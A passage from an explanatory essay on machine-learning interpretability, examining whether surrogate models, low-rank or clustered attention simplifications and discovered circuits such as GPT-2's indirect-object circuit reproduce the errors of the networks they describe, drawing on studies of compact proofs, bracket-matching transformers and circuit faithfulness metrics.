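Suzuki and Wang use this example to show that the complexity of the whole environment is the wrong quantity for their theorem. The example is also encouraging for surrogates. If the altered distribution is the target model and the simple one is the surrogate, the surrogate behaves almost the same as the target despite having a far shorter description.

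Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues for a limit that does not involve performance or the environment. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the target model. Suppose a surrogate with a shorter program agreed with the target on every input. Then the surrogate's program would also compute the target, which would have a program shorter than its shortest. So a surrogate that is simpler than its target must differ from it somewhere. (Rao calls this difference "error", but it is what the first section called the remainder.)

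The argument is correct, but "somewhere" could be a single input that never comes up. Rao's stronger result is that any much simpler explanation of a random function must be substantially wrong. Counting makes this plausible. There are 2^1,048,576 functions that take twenty yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output, and fewer than 2^10,001 of them have programs of 10,000 bits or less. But training does not choose functions at random. A network that predicts well on new cases has usually learned some regularity, and a surrogate may be able to capture it.

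Rao's argument also doesn't rule out replacing a complicated model with a simple one that does the job equally well, as Rudin recommends. Suzuki and Wang's theorem excludes this when the right outputs are complex enough, because a simple model would be its own short and completely faithful explanation.

### Is the missing part where the errors are?

Neither theorem shows where the target model makes errors. Suppose two networks each put 10,000 English verbs into the past tense, and an analyst describes both with the same surrogate, "add -ed".

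Network A has memorised the past tenses of 190 of the 200 irregular verbs it is given, such as "slept" and "went". It treats the other ten as regular and produces words like "weeped". The surrogate disagrees with the network on the 190 memorised verbs, so its fidelity is 98.1 percent, but it reproduces all ten of the network's errors.

Network B receives only regular verbs. It adds -ed to most of them but garbles 190, for instance turning "walk" into "walken". The surrogate again has 98.1 percent fidelity, but it reproduces none of the network's errors.

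In both cases the surrogate had to leave something out, and it omits a list of 190 exceptions. These are right answers for network A and errors for network B. The theory gives good reason to believe that a short description of a complex system loses something, but whether it loses the errors depends on the system and can only be determined by measurement.

### Assuming the worst about what is missing

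An analyst can try to work out how much harm the part a description leaves out could do, even without knowing what that part does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

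Judging by their weights, the networks seemed to work in a simple way. Transformers use a mechanism called *attention* to set how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these networks, attention rose steeply with the size of the number, so that 40 received about 3.4 times as much as 39. The networks then copied the number that received the most attention. Other parts seemed to have almost no effect. When Gross and colleagues removed the part that made attention depend on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

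They then used this account to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and an argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. The obvious calculation is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An account of the mechanism makes it possible to check many inputs at once, by calculating what the explained parts contribute and setting the unexplained parts to the values that would most harm the correct answer. (Ordinary ablation sets them to a neutral value instead.) If the correct number still scores highest, the network must be right on all of those inputs. Otherwise the calculation counts the network as wrong on all of them.

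Suppose the explained parts give the right number a score 5 points above the next highest. If the unexplained parts can change this lead by at most 2 points, the answer must be right. If they could change it by as much as 6, the calculation counts the input as a failure, even if the actual change is only 1.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
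| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 0.702 |

The names "cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how quickly the work grows with the range of possible numbers. The cubic proof relies on the fact that a network of this design must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers. The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so it can treat all sufficiently small numbers together. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely.

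These proofs limit where a network's errors can be, which a fidelity score does not do, but they don't explain the errors. The network is right on every input that passes, so all its errors must be among the inputs that don't. At the average accuracy, a network gets about 13,000 inputs wrong. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 candidates, of which one in 60 is a real error, and the sub-cubic proof leaves 5 million, of which one in 370 is a real error.

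The account of the mechanism is more helpful here. The copying step was unreliable for numbers below about 7, so inputs made up entirely of such numbers are a likely source of errors. But only 2,401 inputs have nothing above 6, so they could account for less than a fifth of the errors at the average accuracy. Near-ties could be another source. With 40, 39, 39 and 39, a ratio of 3.4 gives the largest number only 53 percent of the attention. Both explanations are guesses, but they are easy to check because the correct answer for every input is known.

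Assuming that remainders combine in the worst possible way becomes much less useful as they accumulate. The networks compute attention by multiplying four grids of numbers. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler grid and leave only a small remainder. When they simplified the four grids separately and made the worst-case assumption, the limit on the total remainder was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

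For example, if 100 remainders are each +1 or −1 at random, their total will typically be around 10 in size but could be as large as 100. Multiplication makes the gap between the typical and worst cases wider. If each layer of a network usually leaves the size of a disturbance unchanged but could triple it, the worst case after ten layers is 59,049 times the usual one.

If the analyst understood the remainders, they could work out which ones cancel. For instance, two contributions may depend on the same input number, and taking the worst case of each separately allows that number to have two different values at once. Gross and colleagues partly corrected for this, and without the correction their sub-cubic guarantee fell from 0.702 to 0.349. But a remainder with no structure has no short description, so the analyst has to calculate its effect in full or assume the worst. Gross and colleagues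 suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such remainders don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens.

That would be reasonable for estimating accuracy, but it is less helpful for explaining errors. An error may occur on precisely the rare input where many small remainders happen to point the same way. (Replacement models, which leave a remainder at layer after layer, face the same difficulty.)

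### When is an omission harmless?

Philosophers of science often accept omissions because successful theories contain many of them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It treats molecules as if they never interacted, although they do. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions have almost no effect on the quantities in the equation, and leaving them out makes that clear.

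Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the gas law to defend surrogates such as LIME against critics, including Rudin, who regard them as mere rationalisations. The critics point out that a surrogate computes a different function from its target and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts this but denies that it prevents understanding, since the gas law also misdescribes its target and sometimes gives wrong answers. Fleisher thinks a false assumption is more likely to be a useful idealisation if it simplifies the model, indicates what doesn't matter and draws attention to a real causal pattern.

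This is a good reply to the objection that imperfect fidelity alone disqualifies a surrogate, but it doesn't show that a particular surrogate has left out the right things. The philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed a stricter condition, that an idealisation may omit or distort only factors that make no difference to whether the phenomenon being explained occurs.

Páez doubts that simple surrogates can meet this condition. Methods for building them usually produce many equally accurate candidates that rely on different features, but there should be only one correct account of what made the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends reporting all the candidates that the evidence can't distinguish, instead of picking one arbitrarily. Páez still defends surrogates as practical tools, valuable if they help people use a system and predict how it would respond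 to changes. A doctor might learn from a decision tree which habits affect a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, even if another tree would have worked as well.

Páez gives up on Strevens's condition on the grounds that there is no known ground truth for choosing between the candidates. This seems too pessimistic, since changing an input and rerunning the target model, as the previous section suggested, can often settle which features matter.

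Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a test along these lines called *elimination*. If the surrogate treats some features as irrelevant, removing them from the target model's input should not change the target's decision. Sullivan contrasts this with *map*, a standard of perfect fidelity that requires only that the surrogate and target give the same outputs, so a surrogate could meet it while giving the wrong reasons. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the elimination test to LIME or SHAP, but doubted that either method would pass reliably, given known weaknesses such as sensitivity to small changes in the input.

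Whether an omission is harmless also depends on the question being asked. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Its developers later removed this assumption because it shifted blame from motorways to farms. The shortcut might have been acceptable for some purposes, but not for deciding who was responsible for the pollution.

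A short description can explain an error only if what it leaves out makes no difference to whether the target model goes wrong. Suppose the bank's network gives applicants from certain postcodes 5 extra points, and the analyst's rules leave this out. For the borrower in the first section, the network forecast 90, the rules gave 85, and the true figure was 40. The omission does little harm here, because both forecasts are far too high and the bank, which lends at 80 or above, would lend on either. But suppose the network forecasts 82 for another applicant, the rules give 77, and the loan goes bad. The bank lent only because of the same 5 points, so rules that omit them can't explain the bad decision.

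A surrogate that reproduces an error may still not explain it, as the beagle example in the previous section showed. The rule "add -ed" correctly predicts that network A will produce "weeped", but it can't explain why the network gets "weep" wrong and "sleep" right, because it omits the network's memorised list, which contains "slept" but not "wept".

Researchers could adapt Sullivan's elimination test to errors by running it on inputs that the target model gets wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer after the supposedly irrelevant features are removed, that is some evidence that omitting them from the surrogate was justified. If the answer becomes right, the surrogate probably leaves out part of the cause of the error. Sullivan suggests that passing the test with high probability might be enough for debugging. As with fidelity, researchers should measure that probability separately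 on the wrong answers.

Physicists can trust the ideal gas law partly because they know when it becomes inaccurate. At high pressure, they switch to a more complicated equation that includes the interactions between molecules. A surrogate with a good average score usually comes without a description of where it is inaccurate.

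## Simplified internal representations on unfamiliar inputs

Instead of building a surrogate from a network's outputs, researchers who can see inside the network can simplify some of the numbers it computes on the way to its answer and leave the rest unchanged. They can then run the simplified network on any input and compare its answer with the original's. But even if the answers match on inputs like the training data, they may not match on unfamiliar inputs, where networks tend to make more mistakes.

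### Three ways to simplify attention

For every item in the input, a transformer's attention mechanism computes three lists of numbers, called the item's query, key and value. To score item j from the position of item i, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, number by number, and adds up the results. This is written qᵢ · kⱼ. The share of attention that goes from i to j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

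Queries and keys determine each item's share of attention. The network then passes on an average of the items' values, weighted by these shares.

Queries and keys often contain dozens of numbers, which makes them hard to interpret. One remedy is to record them for a sample of inputs and find the directions along which they are most spread out, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD). If u₁, u₂ and so on are these directions, the score is a sum with one term for each:

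q · k = (q · u₁)(k · u₁) + (q · u₂)(k · u₂) + …

Keeping only the first r terms gives a *rank-r* surrogate. With r = 2, a researcher can plot every query and key as a point on a page.

Another option is to cluster the queries and keys and replace each one with its cluster's centre. With 16 query clusters and 16 key clusters, a table of 256 scores describes where attention goes.

Researchers can also leave the queries and keys unchanged and give all the attention to the highest-scoring item. This *one-hot* attention requires no sample of inputs, whereas the directions and clusters depend on the sample researchers collect.

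### A network that matches brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested all three simplifications on small transformers they had trained to continue strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, with at most 10 brackets open at once. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so after "( [ ]" the only correct closing bracket is ")".

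A two-layer transformer can solve this task in a way people understand. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In "( [ ]" the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the second layer finds "(" at the last position. Plots of the trained networks' internal activity suggested that the networks did something similar. Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second layer's attention, using queries and keys from 1,000 training strings.

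They then tested the networks on several sets of 20,000 strings. The familiar set repeated patterns of opening and closing from the training strings, but with different bracket types. Other sets contained new patterns, or nesting as deep as 20. Because the familiar strings were all short, Friedman and colleagues split the new patterns into short and long strings to separate the effects of novelty and length. On brackets at least 10 positions apart, the original networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75 percent accurate on the deep strings.

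One measure of agreement was how often the surrogate and the original predicted the same closing bracket, which is fidelity in the sense used so far. The other was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention patterns:

JSD = ½ Σ aⱼ log(aⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ bⱼ log(bⱼ/mⱼ)

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the shares of attention that the two models give to item j, and mⱼ is the average of aⱼ and bⱼ. The divergence is zero when the attention patterns are identical.

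A surrogate that kept only four of the 32 directions agreed with the original network nearly 100 percent of the time on familiar patterns but deviated considerably from it on new ones. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. Since the original networks made almost no mistakes on new patterns, nearly every disagreement there was a mistake by the surrogate. Using the surrogate to forecast the network's errors would therefore have meant predicting failures that did not occur.

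### Which mistakes carried over

The original networks got about a quarter of the brackets wrong on the deep strings, so there are mistakes to explain. Friedman and colleagues compared one network's mistakes with those of a rank-8 surrogate. The overall patterns were similar, but the surrogate did badly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the network succeeded.

To see how the mistakes arose, they checked which bracket received the most attention in wrong predictions. At depths included in the network's training data, both models tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low.

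The size of this mistake follows from how the network represents depth. Every bracket raises or lowers the depth by one, so the depth alternates between odd and even along the string. The queries and keys represent this alternation prominently, and the rank-8 surrogate keeps it. A network that represents odd or even clearly but exact depth imprecisely can confuse depth 5 with depth 3 or 7, but will seldom confuse it with 4 or 6. Someone investigating the error can learn from this which step went wrong and why it went wrong in that particular way.

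Beyond depth ten, the surrogate's attention mistakes no longer matched the network's. Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a network trained from a different random starting point and found a similar divergence. At depths above 15, the second network's surrogate was more likely than the network itself to attend to a bracket four levels too shallow. The surrogate could therefore help explain some of the network's mistakes at familiar depths, but it would explain mistakes at unfamiliar depths wrongly. Tests on familiar strings, where its fidelity was excellent, did not reveal this problem.

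Even at familiar depths, the evidence does not establish that the two models fail on the same inputs. The comparison pools many strings, so the models could make similar patterns of mistakes on different strings. And with 20 types of bracket, they can give different answers even when both attend to the wrong place. Measuring how often one model reproduces the other's errors would require comparing their answers string by string.

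One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction, with slightly higher accuracy than the original on the deep strings, though it matched the original closely on familiar and new patterns. Its advantage was greatest at the deeper levels, and in cases where the original gave the correct bracket the most attention but also gave a good deal to others. Putting all the attention on the bracket that already had the most removed the influence of the others and so prevented the mistake. This surrogate can't explain those mistakes because it doesn't make them, and the same was true of the rule list in the first section that happened to output the true repayment of 40.

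Comparing the two models can still help explain errors. If a wrong answer becomes right when all the attention goes to the top bracket, spreading attention too widely probably caused the error. An analyst who looked only at the one-hot version would miss this, because that version leaves out the extra attention.

### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. Each had four layers with four attention *heads*, which are attention mechanisms that run in parallel. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same for characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

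Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. But it was no lower on Java functions that were more deeply nested than those in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest this is because brackets in real code, unlike those in the artificial strings, are partly predictable from the surrounding text. In line with this, the gaps grew somewhat when they assigned the brackets' types at random and added more types.

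The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and common keywords. Agreement on repeated names was notably low for one head, falling to 75 percent on Java and 61 percent on one of the unseen languages when the researchers kept 16 of its 64 directions. The head seems to be part of an *induction head* mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes whatever followed it more likely. Copying a name requires attention to exactly the right place, which may be why removing the other directions affected this head so much.

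These percentages cover only correct predictions that were lost, since they exclude everything the original got wrong. For closing brackets, the researchers also reported agreement on the original's mistakes. This was lower overall than agreement on its correct predictions, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code was generally smaller for mistakes. So the surrogates were less faithful on errors even in the language they were fitted to.

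### Why rare inputs can need weak directions

The directions and clusters come from a sample of inputs, so they may omit something that matters only on inputs outside the sample. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for house prices similarly lost fidelity at the lowest incomes, which were outside the range used for training. In the bracket networks, queries and keys for depths above ten lay roughly where the shallower ones would suggest, but closer together. The network may separate them using further directions, which SVD would discard because shallower strings hardly vary along them.

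If so, fitting the surrogate on some deep strings should help. Friedman and colleagues suggest this but think it would work only in some cases, because a feature can be present in the sample and still account for little of the variation. How strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is in training and how hard it is to compute, but neither determines how much the feature matters for a particular answer.

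A weak direction changes the answer only when the result is close, like the 5 postcode points that the bank analyst's rules left out. On a typical string, the main directions alone put the right bracket far ahead. On an unusual string, they might put the wrong bracket slightly ahead, and the network then gets the answer right only with the weak direction.

Simplified networks remain faithful to the originals on some unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues also trained networks to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. In one test, the verb "jump" had appeared in training only on its own, but the simplified networks matched the originals as closely on longer instructions containing it as on familiar ones. Earlier work had found that networks that succeed at this task represent "jump" much like other verbs. On instructions that required longer outputs than those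 in training, the simplified networks were slightly but consistently less faithful.

### Does the pattern hold in larger models?

Engineers have since tried low-rank simplification on much larger models, mainly to save memory. A language model stores keys and values for every token it has processed so far, and storing fewer numbers for each token reduces the memory needed for long texts.

Measurements in two papers confirm that the directions depend on the text used to find them. *OjaKV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fitted directions to Wikipedia text in Llama models with 7 to 8 billion weights. These directions left out 3.5 percent of the signal on Wikipedia text but 25.5 percent on news stories. Updating them on the opening of the news text reduced this to 9.7 percent. *SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) kept 32 of the 128 directions in each head of Llama-3.1-8B and tested how many of the 64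 most-attended tokens (words or pieces of words) in computer code the simplified scores could identify. With directions fitted to literature, the scores identified 62 percent of them in the typical head. With directions fitted to code, they identified 74 percent, still missing about a quarter.

Zhang also found a case where more fitting data made the result worse. Language models often give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and that token's key is unlike the others. Because the first token occurs only once per text, it has less influence on the choice of directions when the sample is longer. Zhang used the simplified scores to pick 128 tokens out of about 32,000 and computed exact attention over those. The selection included the first token 99 percent of the time when the directions were fitted to the first 512 tokens, but only 47 percent of the time when they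 were fitted to the full text.

Losing one token out of 128 hardly affects the score for finding the right tokens. But the model's perplexity, which is higher when its predictions are worse, rose from 10.7 to 29.6 as the fitting sample grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Always keeping the first four tokens lowered perplexity to 10.5. This supports the idea that a weakly represented feature can be crucial. It also shows that adding data does not help if the fitting method still favours whatever is common.

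Variation can be a poor guide to importance even when the subject of the text stays the same. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, simplified the activity passing between the layers of GPT-2, an older language model, and tested it on the same kind of text. Eight of the 768 directions held about 95 percent of the variance, but keeping only those raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Salfati also replaced whole layers with linear formulas. Replacing one layer could work well, but each replacement changed the inputs to later layers. After five replacements, the formulas' R² had fallen from 0.94 to 0.60. A surrogate with several simplified parts can therefore create its own distribution shift even on familiar text. Friedman and colleagues, who simplified one component at a time, had warned that larger simplifications might cause such a shift.

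The effect on final answers varies much more. Zhu and colleagues found that fixed directions reduced accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 43.3 percent to zero. Their own method, which updates the directions as the model writes and also stores the worst-represented tokens in full, reached only 13 percent. In a separate test of finding information in long texts, most of the improvement came from storing those tokens, so outdated directions were probably only part of the problem.

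Other simplifications transferred well. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), linear reconstructions of keys, fitted on psychology text, preserved roughly 92 percent of a Llama model's accuracy in mathematics. *CARE* (2026) and *RACE* (2026), which also compress attention, report mostly modest changes in performance when the fitting text changes. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads with short Python programs chosen to imitate them on simple stories. They could replace 30 to 40 percent of the heads without significantly reducing scores on six tests of science and common sense. But in two of the models, deleting the same heads did about as well until a third to a half of them were gone, so the scores barely depended on many of the heads that the programs replaced.

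Two models with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. Suppose a model solves 75 of 100 problems and its simplified version solves 69, or 92 percent as many. The simplified version could solve all 25 problems that the original got wrong and fail on 31 others. It would still be a useful replacement for the original, but it wouldn't help explain the original's errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' inner workings, still lists the fidelity of simplified versions among the field's open problems.

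Simple descriptions of a network's internal activity can sometimes predict its general behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 270 models trained to classify strings with one type of bracket. Certain attention patterns on familiar strings usually indicated that a model would classify unfamiliar strings by whether their brackets nested properly, even when the model did not rely on those patterns to apply the rule. Knowing which rule a model follows could help predict which kinds of string it will misclassify. But if the model doesn't use the pattern to apply the rule, the pattern can't show which step produced a particular mistake.

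## Whether circuits reproduce a network's mistakes

A circuit is meant to contain only parts that the network uses. Researchers find one by disturbing the network's parts and keeping the ones that affect the answer. The circuit often gives the same answer as the whole network when that answer is right. Researchers have only recently started to measure how often it does so when the answer is wrong.

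### How researchers find a circuit

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of such sentences.

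Finding and testing a circuit takes four steps.

1. Choose a task, which means a supply of prompts, a rule for the right answer and a set of allowed answers. Here the prompts are templates filled with random names, places and objects. The right answer is the name that appears only once, and the allowed answers are the two names.
2. Measure how much each part affects the answer. To test a head, run the network on a prompt but swap in the output that the head produced on a similar sentence with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name repeats in that sentence, so the swap removes what the task depends on. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the head matters.
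3. Keep the parts with large effects and ablate the rest.
4. Run what is left on new prompts and compare its answers with the full network's.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads by working backwards from the output, first to heads that affect the scores directly, then to heads that affect those heads. Some respond to a name that has appeared before. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this signal to turn attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its score. A few heads, called negative name movers, work against the task by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

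There are several ways to do the ablation in the third step. *Mean ablation* replaces a part's output with its average over many prompts, here prompts with three unrelated names. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the part's output on one other prompt. *Optimal ablation* replaces it with a constant fitted to make the circuit's outputs match the network's as closely as possible.

A circuit can sometimes predict errors. If GPT-2 small rules out a name because it appears twice, it should do worse when both names appear twice, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to". According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Wang and colleagues tried prompts of this kind and the network's performance dropped. These errors come from the network's usual method, so describing the method explains them. But GPT-2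 small also picks the wrong name in some ordinary sentences, where the method ought to work.

### An average that hides the errors

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*. One common version starts from the lead, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong answer. A negative lead means an error. Let m(M) be the average lead in the full network, m(C) the average lead in the circuit, and m(∅) the average lead when everything is ablated. Normalised faithfulness is

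F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

F is 0 if the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 if its average lead equals the network's.

Suppose a network favours the right name by 3.6 on 991 prompts out of 1,000 and favours the wrong name by 0.5 on the other nine. Its average lead for the right name is 3.563. A circit has the same lead on the 991 prompts but favours the right name by 0.5 on the other nine, so its average lead is 3.572. If the empty circuit's average lead is zero, the circuit's faithfulness, F, is 1.003, almost exactly 1, even though it reproduces none of the network's errors.

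Errors are rare here, so they barely affect the average. The formula also measures the right answer's lead, so a circuit that corrects the network's errors gets a slightly higher F than one that reproduces them. F can rise well above 1 if ablation removes parts that reduced that lead.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split the test prompts into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong, and measured the circuit's agreement with the network on each group. On the prompts the network gets wrong, the circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer, so agreement there is error reproduction as defined earlier.

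They generated 100,000 sentences for the indirect-object task, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 884 of them. They then tested the hand-built circuit and circuits found by three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, keeping any whose removal would change the output too much. EAP-IG estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Edge Pruning gives each connection an adjustable switch and learns which ones to turn off. The results with mean ablation were as follows.

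| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (F) | Right answers kept | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-built circuit agrees with the network on almost 99 percent of the sentences, but the network's errors are so rare that a circuit could agree this often without reproducing any of them. This one reproduces about 134 of the 884 errors. It also picks the wrong name in roughly 500 sentences that the network gets right, so only about one in five of its wrong choices is also an error the network makes. For the ACDC circuit, the figure is below one in 20. Anyone who studied these circuits' wrong answers to understand the network's would mostly be studying mistakes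 that the network doesn't make.

Other tasks showed a similar but generally smaller gap. In one, a four-layer transformer reads a Python function whose documentation lists the arguments in order, and has to predict the next argument from 14 options. The model got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong. A hand-built circuit of eight heads had a faithfulness of 1.017 with mean ablation, but kept only 77.1 percent of the model's right answers and reproduced 35.8 percent of its errors.

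Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models (Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Qwen-2.5 with half a billion) on multiple-choice science questions, and tested Llama on subtraction. They used EAP-IG to find circuits of different sizes, the smallest with 0.1 percent of the connections. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 1 percent of Gemma's connections reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's right answers and 54.4 percent of its errors.

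The one clear exception to the pattern was an EAP-IG circuit of 500 connections on the Python task. With mean ablation, it reproduced 69.4 percent of the network's errors and kept 65.6 percent of its right answers. Circuits can therefore reproduce most of a network's errors, but this one's faithfulness was 0.651, the lowest of the twelve results for that task. Optimal ablation made the same circuit a more useful surrogate overall, because it then kept 89.9 percent of the right answers and still reproduced 60 percent of the errors.

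### Did the search overlook the errors?

Circuits may miss errors because researchers look for the parts that produce right answers. This explanation fits the hand-built circuit, since Wang and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the right name's lead. It fits the automatic methods less well, because Zhang and colleagues set these to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. This measure never uses the right answer, and it penalises a circuit for correcting the network's errors.

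Even so, errors made up only 135 of the 13,000 sentences that the methods learned from, so a method could do well while ignoring them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC again and gave the errors half the total weight. On average, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3 to 37 percent, but the share of right answers kept fell from 98.7 to 91 percent. When they instead used 500 errors and 500 right answers, those shares were 44.2 and 91.4 percent.

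This trade-off is poor for a network that is seldom wrong. Per 1,000 sentences like those in the main test, the reweighted circuit would reproduce two or three more errors but about 76 fewer right answers. A shortage of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce errors less well. Even on the harder science test, where Gemma got 38.4 percent of its discovery questions wrong, its circuits usually reproduced right answers better than errors.

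### Were the errors close calls?

A network's wrong answers tend to win by small margins. Ablation shifts every score a little, which could be enough to change a close answer, whether right or wrong. Circuits might therefore reproduce errors less often than correct answers simply because a larger share of the errors are close.

To test whether narrow margins explain why circuits fail to reproduce errors, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a prompt that the network answered correctly by nearly the same margin. They found matches for 805 of the 884 indirect-object errors. The hand-built circuit reproduced 94.9 percent of the matched correct answers but only 14.8 percent of the errors. If narrow margins were the full explanation, the two rates would be equal.

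The margin of an answer matters more on the science questions. On the harder test, a circuit with 2 percent of Llama's connections kept 80 percent of the right answers, but only 46.7 percent of those with small margins. It kept 54.9 percent of the errors, so the gap between right and wrong answers disappears here once the margins are equal. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained for circuits with 5 to 20 percent of the connections.

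The paired prompts also show how much a circuit's wrong choices depend on the network's. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that keeps 94.9 percent of the network's close right answers picks the wrong name in the other 5.1 percent. The table lists this error rate in the first column and the share of the network's errors that the circuit reproduces in the second. A good surrogate for errors would have a low first number and a high second one.

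| Circuit and ablation | Picks the wrong name when the network is right | Picks the wrong name when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, mean | 5.1% | 14.8% |
| ACDC, mean | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| Edge Pruning, mean | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| EAP-IG, mean | 18.1% | 42.4% |
| Hand-built, resample | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| EAP-IG, resample | 26.6% | 51.8% |

On close sentences, the ACDC circuit is hardly more likely to pick the wrong name when the network does than when it doesn't. With resample ablation, the hand-built circuit reproduces 40 percent of the network's errors, up from 14.8 percent, but mostly because it picks the wrong name more often in general. It also does so much more often where the network is right, and the difference between the columns grows only from 10 points to 11. The EAP-IG circuit does better, with a difference of about 25 points for both kinds of ablation, although it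 is also by far the largest of the automatic circuits.

A high rate of error reproduction can therefore be easy to achieve. In another attempt to recover errors, Zhang and colleagues filled in the ablated parts with activity taken from prompts that the network gets wrong. This helped, but adding a constant to the wrong name's score helped at least as much. Because the constant is the same for every sentence, it can't explain why the network fails on some sentences and not others.

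### Do the causes lie outside the circuit?

The network's errors might depend on parts that the circuit leaves out. If so, adding back those parts, but not other parts, should reproduce the same wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with the hand-built circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position in the sentence, for a set that restored errors without losing many right answers, and chose 63. On 26,000 new sentences, error reproduction rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while the share of right answers kept fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. The expanded circuit reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 right answers. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors. Adding a constant to the wrong name's score, with the same loss of right answers, reproduced only 20 percent.

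These controls make it hard to attribute the missing errors to close calls or a general bias. Reproducing most of the errors also took a less compact circuit. The original circuit described the task with 26 heads, each at one position, while the expanded one uses 89 such combinations.

The additions also helped to show how some errors arise. One of the sentences introduces Sara and Courtney, then continues "Courtney gave a bone to". GPT-2 small favours "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues traced this to information about the object, the bone, which changes how the S-inhibition heads respond to the repeated name. The name movers then attend to Courtney and copy the wrong name. To check this, the researchers fed the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers in the original circuit. The circuit then gave the wrong answer in 120 of the 137 sentences. It already contained the heads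 that copy the wrong name, but lacked the input that causes them to do so.

A further test replaced the object with "snack", but only in the information that the added heads pick up from the object's position. This corrected 107 of the 137 answers. Holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed undid 68 of those corrections, so a large part of the object's influence passes through those heads. It is still unknown which property of a bone matters.

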